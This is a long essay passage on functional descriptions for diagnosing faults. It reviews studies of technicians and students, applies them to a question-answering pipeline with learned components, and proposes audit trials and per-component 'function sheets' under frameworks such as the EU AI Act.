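The engineer who diagnosed the five-component circuit used the fact that M1 multiplies without asking how it does so. Van Eck and Weber (2014), in *Function Ascription and Explanation*, argue that this kind of omission is an advantage, because the best explanation of a malfunction describes functions and leaves out most of the mechanism. They disagree with philosophers, including Carl Craver, who hold that a more complete account of a mechanism always explains more.

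Van Eck and Weber start from the principle that an explanation should include everything that made a difference to whether something happened, and nothing else. Someone who asks why an electric screwdriver has failed wants to know how it differs from one that works. The two probably share most of their mechanism, so describing all of it would make the answer harder to find. If the motor no longer turns electricity into enough torque, that is the explanation. Van Eck and Weber accept that someone who asks how a screwdriver works needs the full mechanism.

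Bell and two colleagues developed a method for failure analysis. It describes a car's stop light, for example, by a trigger (the driver presses the brake pedal), an effect (the red lamps light up) and a purpose (to warn the driver behind). If the driver presses the pedal and the lamps stay dark, the analyst should check the lamp circuit and its connection to the pedal. If the lamps are lit when nobody is touching the pedal, she should start with the connection. She can ignore the pedal's levers and most of the electrical details.

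The argument is convincing for explanations given after someone has found the fault, but less so for the search. An analyst who knows the trigger and effect can tell that the stop light has failed, but she knows to check the lamp circuit only because she knows what lies between the pedal and the lamps. Similarly, in the five-component circuit, knowing that F should equal AC + BD is enough to detect the failure, but deriving the four diagnoses also requires knowing how the components are connected.

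Knowing how components fail can also help rule some of them out. De Kleer and Williams describe an earlier program, SOPHIE, that stored all the known ways each component could fail. SOPHIE ruled out a component if none of its known failures would produce the symptoms. For example, if adders of a certain make could only fail by giving 0, then a fault in A1 could not explain an output of 10 instead of 12. A purely functional description would not include how the adders fail, so A1 would remain a possible cause.

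The solder bridge is a harder case for van Eck and Weber. The engineer needed to know which pins were neighbours, and the functional diagram didn't show that. Once she has found the bridge, "solder joins these two pins" is a short and complete explanation, but it describes a physical defect, and no listed component has failed to perform its function. Van Eck and Weber treat functional explanations and incomplete sketches of a mechanism as much the same thing, so they could perhaps count this explanation as functional. Their claim would then be that short explanations of failures are better than long ones, which is true but doesn't tell an engineer what she can safely ignore while she is still looking for the fault.

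### Where learned components break the assumptions

The service that answers questions about leave resembles the chain of inverters because its three components work in sequence and an auditor with the logs can read the intermediate values, much as the engineer reads X. But the method needs more than these two similarities.

The engineer can calculate that M1 should produce 6. The answer writer is supposed to reply on the basis of the passages, and many different replies would do that. An auditor can often recognise a bad reply, but she cannot calculate the right one in advance and trace its effects through the rest of the service.

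The auditor also cannot reason backwards, because she can infer very little from a reply of "sixteen" about which passages the answer writer received. The engineer found the second conflict set by working out one of an adder's inputs from its output. If she could not run either adder backwards, she would lose that set, and M2 would remain a suspect on its own. Hamscher and Davis recommend describing devices in a way that makes such inferences easy.

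The assumption that the design is correct is less reliable for learned components. A broken multiplier differs from others of the same type, so replacing it will fix the circuit. But if training has left the answer writer prone to misreading tables, every copy will misread them, so replacing it won't help. The component matches its design in the sense that it is exactly what training produced. Davis put design errors last on his list, which makes sense for circuits that have already worked, but an auditor should consider them much earlier for a learned component.

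Failures may not be independent either. The answer writer and the citation checker are both language models, perhaps trained on much of the same text, so a sentence that misleads one may well mislead the other. The auditor would then be wrong to treat a double fault as a hundred times less likely than a single one. Language models also often choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. De Kleer and Williams excluded components that behave like this.

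Between components, the auditor can ask a knowledgeable person whether each intermediate text is acceptable. If the passages given to the answer writer are wrong, she has found an error, but it may not have caused the bad reply, since the answer writer might have gone wrong even with the right passages. She can test this by giving it the right passages and running it again. Inside the answer writer, the difficulty is more basic, because nobody specified what the parts should do, so she has nothing to compare their behaviour with.

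## Whether functional descriptions help people find faults

People may skim a functional description, misread it or believe it when it is wrong, whereas a diagnosis program uses every line its programmers supply. The only good way to find out whether these descriptions help people is therefore to run experiments with people. Researchers have run such experiments with trainee technicians, engineering students and machine-learning engineers.

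### Technicians looking for a fault

The most encouraging result comes from Structured Troubleshooting, a training course that Schaafstal, Schraagen and van Berlo designed after observing technicians at work, as described in *Cognitive task analysis and innovation of training*. The course teaches a search strategy that would suit any equipment and a functional decomposition of the specific equipment at several levels. For a radar set, the top level might show a transmitter, a receiver and a display, and the next level the circuits inside each. If the signal entering the receiver is good and the signal leaving it is bad, the technician can ignore the transmitter and the display and repeat the check among the receiver's circuits.

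Technicians who took this course solved twice as many malfunctions as those who had traditional training. They also needed less time, and the course was shorter. *Structured Troubleshooting* (2002) reports that instructors could cut the traditional training by 33% without loss of performance.

The decomposition may not account for all of the improvement, because the technicians learned the strategy at the same time and the new course was also more practical. *Training of systematic diagnosis* describes two studies of naval maintenance technicians that help a little to separate these influences. Novices had trouble recalling the right knowledge when they needed to think of possible causes or test them, and they lost track of where they were in the search. The researchers built a computer system to guide them, but its guidance on strategy did not help, possibly because the novices lacked basic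 troubleshooting skills. If strategy alone achieves little, the decomposition probably contributed something to the success of Structured Troubleshooting. But a computer system that gives advice is very different from a whole course. Schaafstal and colleagues also compared the complete course with traditional training, so their result does not show how much each part contributed.

Another experiment looked at separate stages of the search. Researchers used descriptions and diagrams of the flow through five chemical plants to teach trainees to predict which symptoms a failed item would cause elsewhere in the plant, and to list every item whose failure could explain a given set of symptoms. The second task is the same as listing the suspects for a faulty circuit. The trainees missed fewer possible causes than a control group and wrongly listed fewer items that could not have caused the symptoms.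 They kept this advantage on plants they had never seen, including some that combined features in new ways.

However, the trainees were no more accurate than the control group at finding the actual fault, although their search seemed to have improved, judging by the instrument readings they asked for. Knowing how a plant fits together seems to help most at the start of a search. To identify the fault, a technician also needs other knowledge, perhaps about how each kind of part tends to fail.

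*The training effects of principle knowledge on fault diagnosis performance* (Ham, Han and Yoon, 2007) compared two kinds of knowledge that people use to diagnose faults. Procedural knowledge consists of diagnostic rules, such as which part to check when a certain symptom appears. Principle knowledge is an understanding of how the system works. Earlier experiments had found that teaching rules was more effective than teaching principles. The participants diagnosed faults in a simulated logic circuit with 41 gates of three basic types. Teaching them principles helped, but how much depended on the problem's complexity.

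This matters to an auditor because diagnostic rules come from experience, and nobody has much experience with a newly built system. But the circuit in the experiment was not part of any recognisable device, so its gates had inputs, outputs and connections without a purpose that a user would care about. The experiment therefore supports teaching people how parts behave, but leaves open whether telling them what the parts are for also helps.

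### Students learning how a system works

Satchwell's *Using Functional Flow Diagrams to Enhance Technical Systems Understanding* tested understanding rather than fault finding. The participants were University of Illinois aviation students learning about the electrical systems of King Air aircraft. Their training manual contained 39 schematic diagrams, which show parts as abstract symbols joined by lines. Satchwell made a second version with a functional flow diagram before each schematic. The flow diagrams showed the main components and how each affects the next.

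Twenty students used the new version for four weeks, and 14 students in another class were supposed to use the original. In the third week, Satchwell found that at least six of the 14 had seen the new diagrams. Some of them shared rooms with students who had the new manual. He discarded the whole class's results and instead used those of ten students who had taken the course a year earlier, when they were the control group for a previous study.

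The table gives the average share of test questions that each group answered correctly.

| Skill tested | Functional diagrams and schematics | Schematics only |
|---|---|---|
| Relating inputs, processes and outputs | 83% | 62% |
| Identifying electronic symbols | 91% | 75% |
| Predicting what will happen | 76% | 63% |
| Tracing a diagram | 74% | 83% |
| Recalling earlier learning | 78% | 76% |
| Identifying relationships and patterns | 78% | 76% |

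The differences in the first four rows were statistically significant, including the one that favoured the control group. Satchwell had expected students who relied on schematics to become better at tracing them, because they had to do it repeatedly. Technicians need that skill to follow a wire to a break, so functional diagrams could do some harm if students use them instead of practising with schematics.

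Satchwell also sorted the questions by whether they concerned structure, function or behaviour. Students with the new manual scored higher on function (10.75 against 8.10), but not significantly higher on structure, behaviour or the test as a whole. In the previous study, by Satchwell and Johnson, the same kind of diagram improved students' understanding of behaviour but had little effect on function. Both studies also used the same ten control students, so chance probably explains part of the difference between their results.

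Satchwell asked students to arrange cards with the names of components into maps of the electrical systems. The average match between the students' maps and an expert's did not differ significantly between the group with functional diagrams and the control group. He also counted every wrong connection that at least half of a group had made, and found 3 in the group with functional diagrams and 34 in the control group. These counts may not be comparable, because the reported statistics suggest that only four control students made maps. If so, a mistake counted in the control group when two students made it, compared with ten in the other group.

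### Engineers predicting failures

An engineer predicting failures has no symptom to start from. *An Experimental Study on Improving Dependability by Inverse Functional Modelling* (Wendland, Sadek and Labenda, 2012) compares the traditional method, FMEA, with inverse functional modelling, in which the engineer reverses each function and looks for physical effects that could cause the reversed version. For example, she reverses "accelerate body" to get "decelerate body", which friction could cause, so she considers whether something might jam.

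The participants were 108 master's students in mechanical engineering, working on a fuel pump. Each pair of students spent 30 minutes on an FMEA of the whole pump. They then separated, and each spent 30 minutes applying the inverse method to one half of it. Wendland and colleagues divided the students into three groups by the total number of failures they had found.

| | Lowest scorers (24 students) | Middle scorers (46) | Highest scorers (38) |
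|---|---|---|---|
| Failures found with FMEA | 6.0 | 8.6 | 10.8 |
| Failures found with the inverse method | 6.5 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| Minutes to the next failure with FMEA | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Minutes to the next failure with the inverse method | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

Students found slightly more failures overall with FMEA, but their results varied less from student to student with the inverse method. Wendland and colleagues conclude that the inverse method suits novices and that its advantage shrinks for experienced engineers. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because the highest scorers were also students and may have been more able or more motivated rather than more experienced. The students also always did the FMEA first, worked on it in pairs, and received a catalogue of possible disturbances only for the inverse method. The catalogue alone could explain why the inverse method's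 results were more consistent.

Both methods started from the same model of the pump, which showed its functions. The experiment therefore compared two strategies for using a functional description and cannot show whether people do better with one than without.

Gladysz and Albers (2018), in *How Do C&C²-Models Improve Efficiency, Comprehensibility and Scope in Failure Analysis*, did vary the description. Their contact and channel models combine a machine's functions with its physical shape. A model marks the surfaces where parts meet and pass on energy, material or information, the bodies that carry these between surfaces, and the relevant outside influences. In one example, waste heat from an engine makes an actuator's housing expand unevenly, and the actuator jams. A list of functions would have no obvious place for the heat, but an engineer can use this model to trace it from the engine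 to the jammed part.

In the first study, 38 master's students worked in small teams to list possible causes of three failures in a race car's gear-shift actuator. Every team had technical drawings and block diagrams. Some teams also had contact and channel models of the working and failed actuator, while the others had simplified sketches and a standard FMEA form. For a broken bearing or a bent bracket, the number of causes found per minute did not differ significantly between the two groups. For a jammed piston, which the students considered the most complex failure, teams with the models found more causes per minute (p = 0.004, r = 0.47, a large effect).

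That p-value is probably too small. The published statistics imply that the test counted all 38 students separately, although each team produced its list together. Counting the 13 teams instead would give a p-value of about 0.1 or higher, which would not be significant. It is plausible that functional models help most with complicated failures, and this would fit the dependence on complexity that Ham and colleagues found, but this study is weak evidence for it.

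Two experts also rated how clearly the teams had described 326 causes. Teams with the models scored significantly higher on all three failures. But the experts considered the models along with the written answers, so they could tell which teams had used them.

In the second study, 42 students, seven of them moderators, looked for possible causes of three failures in a high-pressure fuel pump. Some teams used contact and channel models and others used fault trees, which branch backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Gladysz and Albers recorded where each suggested cause lay. The teams with fault trees concentrated on the area around the failure. The teams with contact and channel models suggested more causes at the pump's boundary or outside it, significantly more for two of the three failures (p = 0.014 and p = 0.022). These were the only significant results among nine comparisons,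 so they need to be replicated. When the failure was a leaking seal, only teams with the models thought of two springs that act on the seal.

Looking further from the symptom would help with many faults, including the blocked steam channel in the kettle. But a distant cause may be wrong, and the researchers did not measure whether the teams found the right one. Contact and channel models also cover only physical and chemical effects. Gladysz and Albers point out that a team drawing a fault tree can switch from the machine to the processes around it. An auditor would need to be able to do the same to find that a clerk forgot to remove the old leave policy.

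Any time the models saved has to be weighed against the time spent drawing them. Gladysz and Albers did not measure the drawing time, but they expect contact and channel models to take longer to prepare than ordinary drawings in most cases.

### Documentation for machine learning

Experiments on machine-learning documentation have mostly concerned data sets and whole models. A datasheet describes a data set's purpose, contents, collection, processing and suitable uses. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked machine-learning engineers to think aloud while they worked with unfamiliar training data for facial recognition. Engineers who had a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one. They also relied on it heavily when working out the details of an issue.

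This is direct evidence that a document can help engineers notice problems in part of a learned system, but it may not extend to faults. If a datasheet states that nobody asked the people in the photographs for permission, an engineer can find the problem by reading it. A description of what the citation checker should do cannot include a defect its writer did not know about, so the auditor has to compare the description with what the checker actually does.

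*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes an experiment that made this kind of comparison. The 16 participants, all with experience of sharing machine-learning models, received an unfinished notebook (a file that combines code with notes) and a model card (a short document about a model for its users). The card contradicted the notebook on the software libraries, the training settings and the description of the data. The researchers did not warn them about the contradictions. Some participants had DocML, a tool that prompts data scientists as they write documentation, and the others did not. The participants later had to build a new model from different features of the same data and update the card.

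The researchers mainly wanted to know how people approach documentation, and their analysis was mostly qualitative. The experiment had too few participants to give a reliable estimate of how often people catch a false statement in a model card. Still, the unannounced contradictions are a good idea that a test of auditors could also use.

*Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems* (2020) studied how people write documentation. Participants documented an AI system under one of three conditions. Some looked at examples first, and some answered questions about what their reader would need. All of them wrote for an imaginary reader with six months' experience of data science and none of neural networks. Documentation that suits this reader might be of little use to an auditor, who needs to know what should pass between two components and how to recognise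 errors in it.

No published trial appears to have measured how many faults auditors find when they have functional descriptions of a learned system's separate components. For now, the case for such descriptions rests on experiments with other kinds of system.

### How far the results carry over

The experiments on technicians probably apply best to pipelines, because an auditor with the right access can read what passes between the components. But a technician can often use a meter to tell a good signal from a bad one, whereas an auditor has to judge, for example, whether five passages are good enough to answer a question. Suppose a pipeline has eight components in a row, and an auditor finds the faulty one in three checks by repeatedly testing at the midpoint. If each judgement is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right with probability 0.9³, or about 73%.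 At 80% accuracy, the figure is 51%. A decomposition that works very well for a radar technician could therefore be much less useful to an auditor with an equally good diagram.

It is also harder to say whether an auditor has found the right answer. In a simulated circuit, the experimenter decides which gate is broken. In the parental leave case, an auditor could reasonably blame either the leftover document or the design, and each diagnosis leads to a different repair.

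The results from the chemical plants are more encouraging, because auditors often meet a system for the first time and the trainees could list suspects in plants that were new to them. If the skill carries over to software, auditors could learn it once and use it on many systems. Auditors can't learn from these experiments how to search inside the answer writer, since all of them relied on an existing description.

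### A trial that would settle the question

The trial could use a working version of the service that answers questions about leave. Each auditor would receive a bad or suspicious reply, the logs and a diagram of the connections, and could run each component separately. She would then say what had gone wrong and where. The researchers would plant the faults in advance, including at least one that auditors could not find from the documents. They should also include a case with no fault, to measure how often auditors blame a working part.

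| Case | How the functional documents bear on it |
|---|---|
| The retriever cuts tables in half | They state that it should return whole tables |
| A program drops one of the five passages before the answer writer receives them | The retriever's stated output no longer matches what the answer writer receives |
| Extra training has made the answer writer round numbers | They state that it should copy numbers exactly |
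| An old policy is still in the collection | They cover only the three components, so they give no hint |
| The citation checker skips bulleted lists | They wrongly state that it checks every sentence |
| The reply looks odd but is correct | They help her confirm that each part did its job |

To separate the effect of the functional documents from that of the search strategy, the researchers would randomly assign auditors to four groups. One group would receive the documents, another would learn the strategy, a third would have both and the last would have neither. Auditors without the functional documents should get something of similar length about the same service, such as a history of its development, because any benefit might otherwise come from having more to read.

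Problems in earlier experiments justify some precautions. The groups should not be able to share materials, as Satchwell's students did. The researchers should vary the order of the cases, and the markers should not know which group an auditor was in. The researchers should record which logs each auditor opens as well as her final answer, since in the chemical plants the training affected only the search. They should also record how long the documents took to write.

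The trial would have to be larger than most of these experiments. Suppose auditors without the functional documents diagnose 40% of cases correctly, and the researchers want to be able to detect an increase to 60%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, the number of independent cases they need with the documents, and again without them, is about

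n = 7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 94

The factor 7.84 comes from the two chosen error rates. Six cases from the same auditor are not independent, because a good auditor will do well on most of them. If the correlation between an auditor's results is 0.2, the number of cases needed in each group grows by a factor of 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, to 188. At six cases per auditor, the study needs 32 auditors with the documents and 32 without. Half of each group could learn the strategy. Testing whether the documents help 20 percentage points more when auditors know the strategy would take about four times as many people, or roughly 250.

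Hiring that many professional auditors would be expensive and difficult. Automated investigators could take part cheaply, but a document that helps a language model might not help a person. The researchers would also need to repeat the trial on a different system, in case the result depended on one well-written set of documents.

If the functional documents helped even auditors who had not learned the strategy, regulators would have good reason to require them from developers. If they helped only in combination with the strategy, auditors would need training as well. If auditors who had the documents found the faults inside the components more often but missed the old policy more often, the documents would give them false confidence. In that case, developers should extend the documents to cover the clerk and the policy collection, and the researchers should retest them.

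## Writing functional descriptions for learned components

The function of the multiplier M1 is X = A × C, and an auditor can check every output of M1 against that equation. Nobody can write such an equation for the retriever in the service that answers questions about leave. Its designer can write that it should find the passages needed to answer a question, but specialists may disagree about which passages those are, and the designer knows that the retriever will sometimes miss them. A useful description of a trained component has to account for both the disagreement and the misses.

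### What training changes

Developers usually train a component because they cannot write down rules for its job. Instead, they collect examples of correct behaviour, such as questions paired with the right passages. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), these data specify the component's correct behaviour, and the specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every possible input. For inputs without an example, developers have to assume that similar inputs should get similar responses. This assumption can fail for questions about leave. "Can I take leave before the birth?" and "Can I take leave after the birth?" differ by one word but may need different passages.

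Examples can also teach a component something that nobody intended. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background of the pictures. Detecting snow was part of the system's causal role but not its intended function, so a developer could have described its purpose in good faith without mentioning snow.

A learned component's performance is also measured as a rate, so an auditor can conclude much less from a single failure than with M1. One wrong product means M1 is broken, but a retriever that misses one passage may be doing exactly as well as its developers expected.

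That rate depends on the inputs as well as on the component. Suppose the retriever misses the right passage for 2% of questions that use the policy's own terms and for 30% of questions that use other words. If 5% of the test questions use other words, the overall rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. Then the employer takes over another company whose staff use different terms, and the share of such questions rises to 40%. The overall rate is now 13.2%, even though the retriever is unchanged. Engineers call this distribution shift. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that developers train on data from a university hospital and then install in a hospital with very different patients.

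### The missing specification

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue in *Feature Interactions on Steroids* that these differences undermine the usual reasons for dividing software into parts. They start with an ordinary tax program in which one component calculates a person's income, another calculates the deductions, and a third writes the tax return. Each component's output is either right or wrong for the input it received. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the fault is in the income component. Correcting a component never makes the whole program less correct, though it may expose another existing bug.

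Neither point holds for an image-captioning system that Kästner and colleagues take from earlier work by Nushi and others. One model lists the objects in a photograph with a confidence score for each. A language model then writes 500 possible captions, and a third model picks the best. For one photograph of a cake, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". There was no blender, but the first model had listed one with low confidence. The second had produced a rather implausible caption, which it ranked 108th. The third had chosen that caption despite the low score for "blender". All three models did somewhat badly, and nobody had specified how much each should compensate for the others' mistakes.

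In another case, the system captioned a picture "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although the picture contained no computer. When researchers corrected the list of objects by hand, the caption got worse and included a person who wasn't there. Kästner and colleagues suspect that the corrected list gave more weight to "glasses", and that the language model rated a person in glasses as more plausible than a teddy bear in glasses. They add that a model may learn to compensate for common mistakes in its inputs, so correcting those mistakes could do harm.

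Kästner and colleagues do not conclude that engineers should stop decomposing systems. Programmers rarely have complete specifications for ordinary software either, and parts with clear specifications can still interfere with each other. In one of their examples, one blog add-on replaces a weather tag with a forecast, and another turns a colon followed by a bracket into a smiling face. The weather tag ends with a colon and a bracket, so the result depends on which add-on runs first. Engineers still divide systems up because nobody can think about the whole of a complex system at once, and it usually works. Kästner and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system as well as its parts, designing it to cope with conflicts, and writing whatever partial specifications are possible.

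When programmers disagree about what an ordinary component should have done, they can usually settle the question and write the answer down, but they may never be able to do that for what makes a good caption. This is a strong argument against treating descriptions of the components as proof that the system works. It matters less to an auditor looking for a fault, who needs to recognise suspicious outputs rather than derive the system's behaviour from its parts. Anyone can see that a caption is wrong if it mentions a blender that isn't in the photograph.

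### What a developer can still specify

Some properties of an output are easy to check even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, a caption should be short, whatever is in the picture. The retriever should return five passages, each copied exactly from a document in the collection and labelled with that document's date. A program can check the retriever's output for these properties on every question, and a failure is as clear as a wrong product from M1. However, this check cannot establish whether the five passages are the right ones.

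For the harder part, a developer can use people as the standard. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, reason that if frost on a photograph doesn't stop people recognising a car, it shouldn't stop a model either. They measured how much a change degrades an image with a score, Δv, that runs from 0 for no visible loss towards 1 for severe loss. They then ran experiments with about 2,000 people to find how much degradation people tolerate from each of eight changes, including frost, blur and altered brightness. For frost, the limit was 0.84, which gives a requirement that a program can check:

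accuracy on frosted images with Δv ≤ 0.84 must be at least as high as accuracy on the originals

A second requirement is consistency. Frost up to a limit of 0.91 should not make the model change its labels more often, whether or not the labels are right.

This is a clever way around the missing specification, and it works without access to the model's internals. But it compares the model with itself, so a model that recognises only 60% of cars in clear pictures meets the first requirement if it also recognises 60% through frost. The method also needs a task that people do well.

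People are fairly good at judging whether two questions mean the same thing, so the method would suit the retriever. Specialists could list wordings they treat as equivalent, such as "parental leave" and "family leave", and the auditor could check that the retriever finds the current policy equally often with each. In the parental leave case, the test would have exposed the problem if somebody had thought of that pair, because one wording would have retrieved the old policy and the other the new one.

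A developer can also limit the claim to stated operating conditions, which safety engineers call the operational domain. For a driving system, it might be motorways in daylight and good weather. Ideally, the system would detect when it had left this domain and refuse to operate. The National Academies point out that the detector may itself use a learned component, for example to recognise fog, and will then make mistakes of its own. Even inside the domain, the system may meet things that nobody anticipated, such as a new type of vehicle.

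### Adapting the engineers' models

Valmyr, Valencia-Romero and McComb, in *A Proposed Extension to the Functional Basis for AI/ML-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that the functional basis, the standard vocabulary of verbs and flows, cannot describe machines with learned parts with enough nuance, and they propose additional flows and functions. In the leave service, for example, text is a signal, so all three components take in signals and put out signals. More specific verbs would help an auditor tell retrieving from checking and compare one service with another. However, even the best verb for the retriever's job would not show how often the retriever fails or on which questions.

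The current industry handbook for FMEA in car engineering lists the five failure types in the kettle's table, plus "degraded over time" and "delayed". In *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) add "early" and explain how the list applies to different kinds of output.

Campean and colleagues use the example of a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. The sign reader outputs the distance to the sign and the speed limit. The distance is in metres and can be too large or too small. The speed limit is a category, because the law allows only certain values. A category cannot be slightly excessive or slowly degrade, so those two failure types don't apply to it, and Campean and colleagues class a wrong limit as a partial function. The sign reader also has to finish with each image before the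 next arrives, so it can be late. It can also be early, and the car might then slow down long before the sign. Without a separate heading for timing, one team might record such a failure as an unintended function and another as an intermittent one.

The list would remind engineers of failures they might forget. Drivers of cars with this feature have complained of violent braking when the system reads too low a limit, and of missed signs that leave the car speeding. But "partial function" covers both reading 50 as 30 and reading 50 as 80, which have opposite effects on the car. Engineers have to separate them later, when they consider the effects of each failure.

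A functional description of a learned component also has to state how often each type of failure happens. A trained sign reader will probably show nearly all of the types at some point, so a list of them alone would rule out very little. Campean and colleagues tried their version on one feature, which they analysed themselves, and did not test whether other engineers find more failures with it.

They also follow the handbook in treating a wrong input as a failure of the previous function in the chain. This suits the tax program, but each model in the caption system has to work with the imperfect output of the one before. The answer writer should also be able to ignore an irrelevant passage among the five, so its description should state how bad an input it is supposed to tolerate.

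### Dividing one requirement into two

Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, divide the requirement itself. To detect objects in a picture, a model must draw a box around each one (localising) and name it (classifying). Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes that it labels "person". Of these, 80 fit a real object, and 72 of the 80 contain a person. Precision is the share of the 100 boxes that are right in both respects, and it splits into two factors, as the supplement *Metric Decomposition* sets out:

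precision = (share of boxes that fit an object) × (share of those with the right label) = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

The theorem in a second supplement, *Reliability Requirements*, follows from this product. If frost lowers neither factor, it cannot lower the product, because both factors are positive. A detector that meets the requirements for localising and classifying therefore meets the requirement for the whole task. People may tolerate different amounts of frost in the two subtasks, and the guarantee for the whole task holds only up to the lower amount.

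The reverse need not be true, as Hu, Marsso and colleagues acknowledge. If frost changed the factors to 0.75 and 0.96, their product would still be 0.72. The detector would pass the overall test even though it had become worse at localising.

Testing the subtasks separately can reveal weaknesses that an overall score hides. Hu, Marsso and colleagues compared two models at detecting people. Both had an average precision of 0.39. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well each model met its requirements, the first scored 0.77 for localising and 0.84 for classifying, while the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. An engineer who mainly needs to know where the obstacles are might prefer the second.

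They also estimate that decomposition can cut the time for experiments with human participants by 33%. Researchers who have already measured how well people localise and classify objects can reuse those results for a harder task, in which people also draw each object's outline. Decomposition doesn't shorten the testing of models, but they report that it adds little computing time.

The method divides the task rather than the model, so it works even when nobody can see inside the model. The project's website, *Decompovision*, presents it as a way to localise failures in the sequence of subtasks. That is fair, but a low score for classifying does not mean that the network contains a replaceable classifier.

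The second factor also depends on the first, because it is measured only on boxes that fit an object. If a developer improves localisation so that the model finds small, distant people, the share of correct labels may fall simply because those people are harder to recognise.

With that caution, the same arithmetic works for the leave service. Suppose the current rule is among the five passages for 95% of questions, and the answer writer gives the right reply for 96% of those. The service gives a correct and properly supported reply 0.95 × 0.96 = 91.2% of the time. This figure excludes replies that are right by luck, which seems reasonable for a service that has to cite its sources.

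### A function sheet for the retriever

The table brings these ideas together in a description of one component. The figures are invented, and each entry has a test.

| Entry | What the sheet states | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Give the answer writer the passages that a staff-benefits specialist would need to answer the question | Specialists choose passages for a sample of questions without seeing the retriever's choice |
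| Inputs | A question in English of up to 100 words, and the policy collection | A program counts the questions in the log that fall outside these limits |
| Outputs | Five passages in ranked order, copied exactly, with tables whole and each document's date attached | A program checks every output |
| Operating conditions | Questions concern leave, expenses or pensions, and the collection contains only policies in force | Each week, someone compares the collection with the personnel department's list of current policies |
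| Acceptable error rate | The current rule is missing from the five passages for fewer than 5% of questions, overall and for each main topic | Specialists check 500 questions drawn at random from the log, plus extra questions on rare topics |
| Known failure modes | Misses a policy that uses different terms from the question; ranks an old version above a new one | The auditor repeats questions in equivalent wordings and adds an outdated policy to a test copy |
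| Effects downstream | The answer writer usually repeats the wrong rule, and the citation checker passes it because the passage supports it | The auditor gives the answer writer wrong passages and counts how often either component notices |

Of the sheet's entries, the one on operating conditions would have caught the leftover leave policy. The sheet covers only one component, but it states what the retriever needs from the clerk, and the weekly check would show that the clerk had not provided it. Someone still has to think of the condition, and a developer who has never seen an outdated policy cause trouble might easily leave it out.

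A test of the error rate has to allow for chance. If the retriever misses the rule for 20 of the 500 questions, the measured rate is 4%, but a retriever with a true rate of 5% would do at least that well about 18% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, the auditor can accept no more than 16 misses.

She also needs to test each topic separately. Suppose ten of the 500 questions are about parental leave and the retriever fails on all ten. That adds only two percentage points to the overall failure rate, so the retriever could pass while returning useless passages to everyone who asks about parental leave. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate for parental leave is below 5%, she would need at least 59 questions about it with no misses.

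The last entry is needed because the answer writer has no specification from which the auditor could deduce what it will do with a bad passage. She can, however, give it bad passages and count the outcomes. The result applies to this combination of components, so the auditor has to repeat the test if the developer replaces the answer writer, even if the retriever stays the same. The sheet should therefore record which versions were running and when.

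### What auditors receive instead

Auditors rarely get anything this specific. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an influential framework for audits that a company carries out on its own systems before release. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The auditors gather datasheets and model cards, borrow FMEA from engineering, try to make the system fail, and keep a file on the history of the design. Most of the retriever's sheet could go into that file. However, the framework mainly helps companies judge whether a product fits their ethical principles, and a model card describes a whole model rather than its place between two others.

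Annex IV of the EU's AI Act lists the technical documentation that developers of high-risk systems must prepare. It includes the system's intended purpose, an explanation of how the software components feed into one another, the expected outputs and their quality, the data requirements, signed and dated test reports, and known limits, including accuracy for particular groups of people. This documentation would help an auditor start looking for a fault. But the annex requires accuracy figures only for the system as a whole, not an error rate for each component or a description of how a component's failure affects those downstream.

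Developers have to keep the documentation available for regulators but do not have to publish it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. A service that only answers questions about leave would probably not count as high-risk.

Functional safety, which covers machines that could injure someone if they malfunction, is closer to the function sheet. As the National Academies describe it, engineers identify hazards, assess the risk of each, choose safeguards, write safety requirements, and then test the design against those requirements. Under the UL 4600 standard, developers of autonomous vehicles and similar products build a safety case, in which evidence and reasoning support every claim. The test column of the function sheet follows the same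 principle.

Safety engineers also start from the harm and work backwards. Someone who asks how an employee could receive the wrong entitlement is quite likely to think of outdated policies, which they might miss if they asked how the retriever could fail instead. It would make sense to do the hazard analysis first and use it to fill in the sheets.

The guidance is less settled where components are learned. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues) describes AMLAS as the state-of-the-art process for showing that such components meet their safety requirements in a specified environment. For robots and other autonomous systems, the University of York's *2.2.4 Verification of requirements for SUDA elements* calls for evidence that each element of the design meets its safety requirements. In June 2024, the entry for how to demonstrate this still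 read "To be determined", though many ordinary verification methods would apply.

Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. Almost two-thirds of these proposed a method or a concept instead of applying an existing one. The audits concerned three kinds of connection, all of which could occur in the leave service:

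- between components, as when the retriever passes text to the answer writer
- between a system and its surroundings, including the clerk and the employee
- between one AI system and another, for example if the employer built the service on another company's model

In the 58 documents, Davis and colleagues counted 33 qualities that auditors assessed or proposed to assess. Only three were specific to integration. Compatibility is whether the connections work properly together, completeness is whether each part of a process has what it needs, and oversight is whether it is clear who has authority over decisions. Each appeared in at most about a tenth of the documents. Technical performance appeared in 69%, usually meaning the model's performance. One team claimed to audit systems for classifying melanomas but reported only measures of the model, such as how many real melanomas it detected.

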